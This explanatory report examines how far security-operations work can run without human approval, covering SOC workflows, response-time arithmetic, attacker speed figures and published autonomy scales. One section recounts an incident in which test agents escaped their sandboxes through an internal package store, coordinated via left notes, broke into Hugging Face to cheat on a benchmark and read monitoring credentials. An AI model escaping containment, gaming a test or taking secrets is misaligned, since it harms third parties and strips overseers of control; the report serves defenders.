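# Measuring autonomy in security operations: how far detection and response can run without waiting for people

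## What does a security operations team do, and where does work wait for a person?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice from a detection rule or a statistical model that some activity may be hostile. Traditionally, a person reads the alert, gathers evidence and decides what to do. Many teams now give part of that work to AI agents, which are AI models that choose their own steps and use tools to reach a goal. Autonomy in security operations is how far the work proceeds without waiting for a person.

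Crowley (2025) found in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, by the training organisation SANS, that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has 2 to 10 people and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. Larger teams divide their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a division in which Tier 1 takes the first look at alerts, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work.

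Their main tools have unhelpful acronyms. A security information and event management platform (SIEM) collects logs, the records that computers and programs keep of their own activity, and searches them for signs of attack. A security orchestration, automation and response platform (SOAR) runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps that people wrote in advance. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) sits on each laptop or server, records what happens there and can cut the machine off from the network. (Vendors call this program an "agent" too, in an older sense that has nothing to do with AI.)

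### One suspicious login, stage by stage

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m., after eleven wrong passwords, someone logs in to a payroll clerk's account from a country where the company has no office.

The first stage is log collection. The login service records each attempt, and the SIEM gathers the records and converts them to a common format, since one product may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". Gaps in collection do more harm than inconsistent formats. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, so the SIEM misses events on the other two. Coalition, a cyber insurer, says data usually takes two to ten minutes or more to become ready for analysis, and an AI agent has to wait for it just as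 a person does.

A detection rule then compares the records with a pattern, such as ten or more failed logins followed by a successful one from a country new to that user. At 2:08 the records match and the SIEM raises an alert. If the rule had required twenty failures, it would have missed the attack, which is called a false negative. A rule that required only two would raise a false positive whenever a traveller mistyped a password twice. The Australian Signals Directorate says false positives are the more common problem, because teams tend to collect too much data. Analysts who review them all day suffer "alert fatigue" and overlook real attacks or reach them late. SIEM rules are only one source of work. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said endpoint alerts trigger a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

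The next step is triage, in which an analyst takes a first look at the alert and closes it, investigates it or escalates it. The analyst records a disposition, a verdict such as false positive, expected behaviour or malicious. Work may already have to wait for a second person at this stage. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), an older account of a SOC analyst's day, describes Tier 1 analysts who escalate suspected attacks because they have little or no authority to act on them.

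Investigation establishes what happened, such as whether the intruder opened payroll files, set the mailbox to forward messages, or tried other accounts from the same address. Anthropic, the AI company, describes analysts moving among five or six tools for a single alert, each with its own query language. Some evidence isn't in any log. A chat thread may show that colleagues had planned the odd activity, and perhaps only the clerk, who is asleep, can say whether she is abroad.

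If the login looks hostile, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. It could disable the account, end its open sessions or isolate the clerk's laptop. Many organisations want a manager or system owner to approve this, since a mistake could stop the payroll run. During recovery, the clerk gets new credentials, the team removes anything the intruder left behind, and the laptop goes back into service. Finally, an analyst tunes the rule, perhaps adding a check against the company's travel bookings. In draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST (2024) grouped incident handling into Detect, Respond and Recover, with lessons from all three used for improvement. It finalised the guidance a year later (NIST, 2025).

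### Playbooks and AI agents

Software has run parts of this sequence for years, but a playbook's author has to foresee what information will be available. Velisaris, in *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, gives an example from IBM, which sells such systems. A playbook isolates any machine that shows known malicious activity, unless it is a server. If no record states whether the machine is a server, the playbook cannot run, and an analyst has to find out. In the same situation, IBM's agent queries inventories, vulnerability records and the EDR system. It infers from the machine's name and network location that the machine is probably an ordinary workstation, and then selects a response.

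An agent can infer a missing fact and continue where a playbook would stop, but it may guess wrong and proceed on that basis.

Anthropic's security team built its own agent system, CLUE, on similar lines, and its technical lead Jackie Bow describes giving the model "access to tools and a goal, rather than a rigid sequence". An investigation averages 25 tool calls, and Anthropic reports that work which would take hours by hand takes three to four minutes. These are the company's own figures, and they concern speed; the team was still working out how to measure accuracy. CLUE can also investigate the same alert differently on different days. Bow's team considers this an advantage, because a second investigation may find something the first missed, but a team learns less from one successful test of an agent than from one successful test of a playbook.

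### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person can be in one of three positions relative to the software doing the work, whatever kind it is. Published autonomy scales make finer distinctions, but most build on these three.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. If the agent concludes that an attacker controls the clerk's account, it recommends disabling the account, which stays open until an analyst agrees. ITBusinessNet's *Why “Agentic AI” in the SOC Still Needs Human Oversight* lists suspending an account, isolating a computer and any action with legal or business impact among the steps that usually need such approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and they want the system's designers or operators,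 not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes this arrangement in similar terms. In the clerk's case, the agent disables the account at once, and an analyst at a console can restore it.

A *human out of the loop* has no part in the individual decision, before or after it. PayPal comes close to this. Its security chief, Shaun Khalfan, told a conference that the company responds at machine speed, without a person, to some threat patterns it considers certain to cause harm (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). This position differs only slightly from a human on the loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, places a fraud detector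 on the loop if people can override its decisions afterwards, and out of the loop otherwise. By that test, PayPal's automatic responses would count as on the loop if staff can undo them.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) also uses "out of the loop" loosely, applying it to Tier 3 analysts whose job is to oversee the AI. It is safer to ask who can stop each step, and until when. The same team may let an agent close harmless alerts without supervision but require a person's approval before it acts on an account.

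### Time measures and the human rate limiter

Teams judge their speed by a few intervals. *Time to detect* runs from the start of hostile activity until a person or tool in the organisation notices it. For the clerk's account, that was 8 minutes, from 2:00 to 2:08. *Time to respond* runs from detection to containment, but some organisations end it at the first action and others at full recovery, so two published figures may not cover the same interval. *Dwell time* is how long an intruder stays on a network undetected. Investigators usually calculate it afterwards, in days, and include cases where an outsider raised the alarm.

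The median dwell time, or how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days in the incidents that the response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). In espionage cases it was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who settle on edge devices, the equipment where a network meets the internet, which often lacks the usual monitoring. A faster analyst or agent makes no difference when there is no alert to triage. Once there is an alert, minutes matter, because attackers can move on from their first foothold faster than many teams can respond.

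Suppose an analyst picks up the clerk's alert immediately and spends 60 minutes investigating. The request to disable the account then waits 30 minutes for a manager's approval. The account is disabled at 3:38, 90 minutes after the alert. Now suppose an agent does the investigation in 3 minutes instead.

| | Investigation | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst investigates | 60 min | 30 min | 90 min |
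| Agent investigates | 3 min | 30 min | 33 min |
| Investigation takes no time at all | 0 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Agent investigates, approval takes half as long | 3 min | 15 min | 18 min |

The investigation became twenty times faster, but the whole process became less than three times faster. A better agent can't bring the total below 30 minutes, because approval still takes that long. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for processors in 1967. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is two thirds and *s* is 20, so the whole process becomes about 2.7 times faster, and even an infinite *s* would make it only 3 times faster. Approval used to take a third of the total time and now takes over 90% of it, so the next improvement has to come from reducing approval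 time.

A step like this is a human rate limiter, meaning that work waits for a person whose speed caps the speed of the whole process. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton applies Amdahl's law to the related field of code security. He writes that once most developers at Anthropic were running several coding agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. In response, the company added automated reviews and kept human review for regulated or critical code.

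The arithmetic above overstates the benefit of a faster agent because it assumes the wait for approval stays at 30 minutes. A manager who needs five minutes per request can handle 12 an hour. If faster agents send 20 an hour, the backlog grows by eight every hour and the wait gets longer.

Alerts also wait in a queue before anyone opens them. *Two Can Play That Game (2018)* modelled a military SOC with help from its managers. It took as normal an average queue of 1,175 alerts and an average wait of one hour before analysis. An agent that starts on each alert as it arrives can remove that wait without changing who approves containment.

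### When there are more alerts than hours

Alerts queue when they arrive faster than analysts can handle them. A thousand alerts a day at 20 minutes each take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 analyst hours. That would occupy 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If analysts spend 80% of a shift on alerts, as *Two Can Play That Game* assumed, the team needs 52 people on duty every day of the week, or about 73 on the payroll before allowing for holidays and sickness. Ten analysts, all on duty at once, would get through about 190 of the thousand alerts.

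SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, similarly calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at 10 minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts at a mid-sized organisation. Many organisations get fewer alerts. In the survey behind Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), nearly three quarters had more than 50 a day, but only a little over a quarter had more than 500. Investigations in that survey took 75 minutes on average, so even 50 full investigations would take over 60 hours.

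During a short surge, managers can move analysts from report-writing and training to alerts, help out themselves and call in off-duty staff. Some organisations pay an outside firm to monitor at night or to do the first triage. Teams that are permanently short of staff ration their attention, usually by severity, the label that a detection tool attaches to each alert. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* describes teams that close most alerts automatically, deliberately ignore low-severity ones and write this practice into their procedures and service contracts. But each tool assigns severity using only its own data. The clerk's login might rank low in the login system and a new forwarding rule low in the mail system, although the two together would worry any analyst.

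Other teams reduce the number of alerts by switching off detection rules. In the survey that Expert Insights reported, two in five respondents had done this or considered it because they could not keep up with the alerts. Respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a material incident. The survey of 250 professionals is self-reported, and it was commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for this problem. The SANS Institute paper puts the uninvestigated share at nearly half. The true share is uncertain but clearly not small, so an AI agent's verdict on a low-severity alert should often be compared with no investigation at all. At Anthropic, before CLUE, lower-confidence signals went unexamined because nobody had the time.

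## How little time do attackers leave for a human decision?

How long an alert can safely wait depends on what the intruder does in the meantime. Companies that respond to break-ins publish yearly figures on how fast intruders work, and people who want software to act without approval often cite the shortest times. The figures cover different intervals and different groups of victims.

### From first access to spread and theft

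The best-known measure is breakout time, which the security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike put the 2025 average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes.

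The 29-minute average covers eCrime, meaning attacks for money, but not espionage. It also excludes intruders who never got past the first machine, since they have no breakout time. A few slow intrusions can raise an average, so more than half of the breakouts may have taken less than 29 minutes.

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers over 750 major incidents in more than 50 countries, all handled by the company's response team, Unit 42. The accompanying announcement, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), reports that attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes "in the fastest attacks", four times faster than a year earlier. Data theft typically took longer.

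Sophos (2026), another security company, found that intruders take 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server, which controls accounts and permissions in many corporate networks. It also found that attackers launch 88% of ransomware and carry out 79% of data theft outside business hours, so a human response often has to start with waking someone up.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access to a second group, which then steals data or installs ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, Mandiant's shortest figure. But the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The first group now installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, and Mandiant's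 *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the second group can then use it whenever it likes, so the attack itself may come later. Ignoring low-severity alerts to save time is now riskier, and Mandiant advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and clean up the infection before the second group acts.

### From patch to exploit

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI models are good at this, and exploits can appear within hours of a patch, according to Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026). In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that during the 12 months to 30 June 2026, groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows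 shrink* (2026) notes that this edition of CrowdStrike's report counted automated attacks for the first time, so it is hard to compare with earlier ones.

Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of that one-week lead.

An organisation that takes two weeks to approve a patch is too slow by any of these measures. Anthropic recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and automating patching wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable. But removing the approval step saves no time if attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists.

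### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes were meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents had inferred the company might host the test's solutions and were trying to cheat.

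The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents left notes for one another there and exploited flaws in it to reach outside websites. Cybersecurity Dive, citing an independent review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and some 700 took part in the attack.

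The technical report by OpenAI gives most of the times below, and the disclosure on 16 July is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Artifactory has failed, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline. |
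| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt system. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a booby-trapped dataset and returns internal configuration data. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
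| 11 July, 20:18 | Agents obtain a key to Hugging Face's private corporate network. |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company, which has already replaced two of them. |

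Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this last exchange that the breach was its own. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

Once the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours over a weekend to gain administrative access across several clusters, the groups of servers that run its services. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on a Thursday and said only that it had detected it "earlier this week". Its fixes included paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend paging had been slower.

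AI did much of the detection and analysis at Hugging Face. A language model sorted security signals, and the correlation between them exposed the intrusion. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job the company would have expected to take days. The company first tried commercial models for this, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on its own machines. Hugging Face says its teams contained the intrusion by closing the vulnerable paths, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials.

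At OpenAI, software raised the alarms and people decided what to do about them. On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine. They solved the test problem three minutes before the shutdowns began. An automatic pause could have prevented most of this, but only if the software had been able to identify what to pause. The alert was for odd account activity, and OpenAI only later connected it to ExploitGym.

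People had enough time to prevent the Hugging Face breach but misjudged the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that responders traced the activity to agents using a message board to move through the network, and that staff let the test continue on 27 June. The agents extracted the first data from Hugging Face's servers two weeks later. A faster process would have helped only if its rule for stopping the test had been stricter than the staff's judgement.

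OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a slow or uncertain person no longer leaves the agents running. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that assessment after it already understood the case. Pausing a test is also less disruptive than shutting down a customer service or payroll, where a wrong action does harm of its own.

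### Which human steps are too slow?

For a decade, many security teams aimed to detect an intrusion in 1 minute, investigate it in 10 and remedy it in 60. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls this rule obsolete. The 60-minute target is about twice the average breakout time, but the targets for detection and investigation are shorter than that average.

In the earlier example, an intruder entered the payroll clerk's account at 2:00 and the alert appeared at 2:08. At the speeds above, the intruder would spread to another system at 2:29, begin stealing data at 3:12 and reach the Active Directory server at 5:24. The table assumes that a person needs 5 minutes to read a prepared case and decide, and that an on-call analyst needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in. The other durations come from the earlier example.

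| Steps after the alert at 2:08 | Account disabled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst investigates (60 min), manager approves (30 min) | 3:38 | After spread and data theft |
| Agent investigates (3 min), manager approves (30 min) | 2:41 | After spread, before data theft |
| Agent investigates (3 min), on-call analyst logs in (15 min) and decides (5 min) | 2:31 | Two minutes after spread |
| Agent investigates (3 min), analyst on shift decides (5 min) | 2:16 | Before spread |

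In this example there is time for the five-minute decision, but not for the manual investigation or the search for someone with authority, and paging someone at night takes slightly too long. Sean Malone, security chief at BeyondTrust, similarly says in SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* that the fastest intrusions leave no time for "handoffs, ticket queues". An organisation can remove much of that delay by letting the analyst on duty disable accounts without asking a manager. Anthropic advises deciding in advance who may authorise emergency containment and how quickly. It would have models collect evidence and write up the incident, and leave containment, disclosure and customer messages to people.

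No arrangement in the table would stop the 27-second breakout, because the alert arrives minutes too late. An AI agent that needs three minutes to investigate would also be too late. Only a control that immediately blocks the login or the next connection could be fast enough.

### Slow intruders and interested parties

Many intrusions last far longer than any approval takes. Those involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers continued access, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they discover such an intrusion they can no longer see how the attackers got in. In 48% of all Mandiant's 2025 investigations, a faster response would not have helped because the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outside party or from the attackers themselves.

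An intruder can spread within half an hour and then stay for months, so speed and duration are separate matters. Sophos reports a median dwell time of three days, and falling, while Mandiant reports 14 days, but their samples differ. Sophos attributes part of the fall to defenders reacting faster, especially among customers who pay for managed detection and response. Mandiant's cases included espionage and many North Korean IT workers who were hired under false identities.

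Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell faster defence. CrowdStrike's announcement of the 29-minute average quotes one of its executives saying that security teams must be faster than the adversary to win, and then promotes the company's automated protection. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that fleets of agents can exploit flaws long before a response with a human in the loop can find and patch them, and likewise directs readers to the company's security products. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first post about the incident ended with a pitch for its own products, and that some observers wondered whether the company had staged the attack. Forlini found no evidence that it had.

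The incident is better documented than the averages, because the victim and the company responsible investigated separately and found the same credentials and outside account. But it is a single case, and the main attacker was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Criminals had no such model in 2025. Some attackers ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's Claude that year, but Mandiant traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the method soon.

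In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes automated responses within set limits, with people still responsible for the highest-impact decisions. He advises other organisations not to begin by building an autonomous security operations centre.

### Buying time through prevention

A security team can also gain time by making the attack harder. Anthropic distinguishes obstacles that are merely tedious, such as unusual port numbers or codes sent by text message, from barriers that hold no matter how patient the attacker is. Because an AI agent can work through tedious steps with little effort, Anthropic recommends credentials tied to a physical device, access tokens that soon expire, and networks that have no path from one system to another.

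If the payroll clerk's login had required a registered laptop and a hardware security key, the guessed password would not have been enough to get in, and nobody would have had to disable the account. Hardware-bound credentials do less against an attacker who exploits a software flaw without logging in, or who already controls the clerk's laptop.

At Hugging Face, the 14 tokens that the agents found might have been useless if they had been set to expire. Expiry would not have fixed the flaw in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets, and the agents could perhaps have reached that flaw through another account. Stricter limits on what each server could access would have slowed the agents' next step, moving from one compromised server to several clusters.

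OpenAI's sandboxes show how isolation can fail. The company had blocked direct internet access but left an indirect route through Artifactory, where the agents found flaws unknown to its maker. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment. It now blocks both direct and indirect internet access in high-risk tests, using two separate layers of network controls so that one flaw should no longer be enough to give agents internet access.

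Full "zero trust", in which every system checks every request as if it came from the internet, takes several years to put in place, according to Anthropic. Other measures limit the damage when a response comes late. Ransomware groups now try to destroy backups before they demand payment, and Mandiant advises keeping copies offline or in a form that nobody can alter, outside the reach of ordinary company accounts. An organisation with such copies can restore its systems even if nobody responded to the alert, although the copies do not help with data already stolen.

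## What do the published levels of autonomy classify?

An autonomy scale sorts systems or tasks into numbered levels, from work that people do by hand to work that software does alone. Researchers and vendors have published several scales for security operations. These scales use similar numbers and names, but some rank what the software can do and others rank what a team allows it to do. Two products at "Level 3" can therefore differ on whether a person must approve an action before the software takes it.

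### Earlier scales for machines and cars

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. OpenAI's plan to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert is close to level 6. None of the three SOC scales below has a separate level for a timed veto.

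*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level, so a SOC could automate log collection almost completely and still leave containment to people.

Most SOC scales take their form from scales of driving automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it doesn't need a driver ready to take over. A Level 5 car can drive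 anywhere a competent human could.

Under SAE International's rules, a level applies to a single feature, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking. A full description also states the conditions in which the feature works, such as road types, speeds and weather. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is designed to do, because no set of tests could establish the level conclusively.

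The safe stop has no clear equivalent in a SOC. If an agent cannot tell whether an intruder controls the payroll clerk's account, leaving the account open may let the attack spread and disabling it may stop the payroll.

### Automation and autonomy

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows the distinction between automation and autonomy from robotics. Automation carries out predefined steps, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons about uncertainty and adapts to situations that its designers never programmed. By this distinction, IBM's playbook, which stops when a record is missing, is automation, while the agent that infers the missing fact is closer to autonomy.

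This distinction does not determine whether a person must approve the result. A playbook can disable the clerk's account with nobody present, while a far more adaptable agent may have to ask first. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) includes human control in its definitions, describing automated systems as following predefined rules while people keep significant control, and autonomous systems as making independent decisions in unpredictable conditions. The unattended playbook fits neither description well, because it follows fixed rules with nobody in control at that moment.

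Mayoral-Vilches also uses human control as a criterion for the top level of his scale, which has six levels and covers tools that test defences by attacking them. He argues that a tool is not at Level 5 if a person can veto its results at any point, even in a later review. His example is XBOW, whose maker advertised it as a fully autonomous tester that needed no human input, although the company's staff reviewed the findings before submitting them to a bug bounty programme. He worries that buyers who mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one will supervise it less, while attackers look for situations that its rules do not cover.

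*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) extends these levels to defence. It classes log analysis as automation, incident response as collaboration between people and AI, and independent detection and response as agency. The three classes overlap at Levels 2 and 4, so the level number alone does not show how people and AI share the work.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from a team at ExxonMobil, uses two scales. The team first grades what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and then decides what it may do, from A1 to A5. Capability sets the upper limit on permission. How far below that limit the agent stays depends on the possible harm, how reversible the action is and the organisation's readiness to answer for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision separate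 from capability. It names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

### A formula for autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, by Ahmad Mohsin and colleagues, defines five levels of autonomy. At Level 0 people do everything. At Level 1 AI ranks alerts and recommends actions. At Level 2 it prepares a response and waits for an analyst to approve critical steps. At Level 3 it carries out defined tasks itself, such as isolating computers, and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. At Level 4 it runs nearly the whole process, and people audit it periodically.

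The framework also expresses autonomy, *A*, as a number from 0 to 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the AI, each from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − *A*. Trust has a formula of its own:

*T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*)

Here *E* is how well the AI explains itself, *P* is its past performance and *U* is its uncertainty. The three α weights add up to 1.

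Suppose disabling the payroll clerk's account has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.6, trust is 0.5, and both λ weights are 0.5. Then *A* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, which is within Level 3's range of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If the account belongs to a senior administrator and the risk rises to 1, *A* drops to 0.65. No level covers that value, because Level 2 ends at about 0.6 and Level 3 starts at about 0.7. A value of 0.4, however, belongs to both Level 1 and Level 2.

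A bigger problem is that when *T* is 1, *A* is also 1 however risky the task, so the formula would let a fully trusted agent shut down a hospital network unattended. With equal α weights, an agent whose past performance is zero can still have a trust score of two thirds if it explains itself perfectly and is never uncertain. And if both λ weights are 1, which the framework allows, an agent with no trust gets an autonomy of −1 on a task with maximum complexity and risk.

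The trust thresholds that accompany the levels are given in words rather than numbers. Blocking a known malicious address needs high trust, and sorting phishing emails with human review needs medium trust. Investigating an attack on an unknown flaw, the hardest task, is marked "low" because, according to the text, analysts have little trust in AI for such work. That entry therefore shows the trust available rather than the trust required.

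The formula is best read as summarizing the reasonable idea that a team should delegate more as trust grows and less as risk grows. Mohsin and colleagues tried an AI assistant, CyberAlly, in simulated attacks on a port and describe its autonomy by level. It began at Level 1, moved to Level 2 for phishing and alerts, and reached Level 3 for some low-risk tasks under supervision. Analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks it had imposed by mistake.

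### SIRP's six levels

Shuja (2026) proposes the SOC Autonomy Framework in *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto*. He is co-founder and chief executive of SIRP, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. The action rate in his table is the share of all incidents that the AI resolves from start to finish without a person approving or changing anything.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Action rate |
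|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | Everything | 0% |
| L1, assisted detection | Finds and ranks alerts | Investigate, decide and respond | 0% |
| L2, automated triage | Adds context, links alerts, filters out false positives | Check the results, investigate and respond | 0–10% |
| L3, conditional autonomy | Investigates, recommends, carries out low-risk actions | Supervise and approve high-impact actions | 20–50% |
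| L4, high autonomy | Handles whole incidents within set boundaries | Monitor, handle exceptions, update policy | 70–90% |
| L5, full autonomy | Runs the whole operation | Set policy | 99–100% |

Shuja proposes the rates as targets, based on experience and industry data, and invites others to test them. The rates leave gaps, so a SOC with a rate of 60% has no level.

Shuja grades a system on four dimensions: the decisions it makes, its action rate, the controls around it and the role of people. The lowest grade determines the level, so a system that makes L3 decisions but has only L1 controls counts as L1. This stops a vendor from claiming a high level without adequate controls, but it can also make a dangerous system look harmless, because an agent that isolates computers with hardly any oversight would get the same label as a tool that only ranks alerts.

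His L4 also differs from SAE's because the AI passes up to 10% of incidents to people, including those it recognises as beyond its competence. Under SAE's driving standard, a feature that sometimes relies on a person to take over belongs at Level 3.

### Grading each kind of action

A third published scale is a matrix with one row for each security workflow. Its five levels are manual (L0), advisory (L1), supervised (L2), conditional (L3) and independent (L4). At L2 the AI performs an action after a person approves it. At L3 it acts alone within set limits and people handle the exceptions. At L4 people review its actions afterwards.

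The team assigns a separate level to each of five kinds of action: reading data, writing, sending messages outside the team, spending and deleting. The same agent might read logs at L4 but delete records only at L2. Each row also lists the person who is accountable for the agent's actions, the harm that remains possible and the date the permission expires.

Writing means making a change that the agent can reverse in the same system without a saved copy. Disabling an account qualifies because the agent can enable it again. Killing a process counts as deleting because the contents of its memory can't be recovered. Ending the clerk's open sessions would probably count as deleting too, for the same reason. If one command disables the account and emails the clerk, it combines writing and sending, and the lower of the two levels applies.

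A reversible action can still do lasting harm. The agent can restore the clerk's access in seconds, but by then the clerk may have missed a payroll run.

### Disabling one account on three scales

The table shows how the published levels would classify four ways of disabling the payroll clerk's account. Shuja grades whole operations, so his column lists the levels at which each way could occur.

| Arrangement | Mohsin and colleagues | Shuja | Action matrix |
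|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends it and an analyst does it | Level 1 | L2 or L3 | L1 |
| The agent does it after an analyst approves | Level 2 | L2 or L3 | L2 |
| The agent does it alone within limits, and analysts handle exceptions | Level 3 | L3 if low-risk, otherwise L4 | L3 |
| The agent does it alone and people audit it later | Level 4 | L4 | L4 |

All three scales call their third level "conditional", but Shuja's L3 includes both actions that need approval and actions that do not. Disabling an account would need approval if it is "high-impact" but not if it is "low-risk", and Shuja does not say which it is. Mohsin and colleagues call Level 4 fully autonomous, while Shuja reserves that description for L5.

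Mohsin and colleagues also contradict themselves at Level 3, where the heading is "Human-in-the-Loop" but the description correctly calls analysts on the loop, since they step in only for exceptions. They mention locking an account as a Level 1 recommendation that needs approval, and revoking access as an example of what AI does alone at Level 4. These actions are nearly the same, and only the person's role differs.

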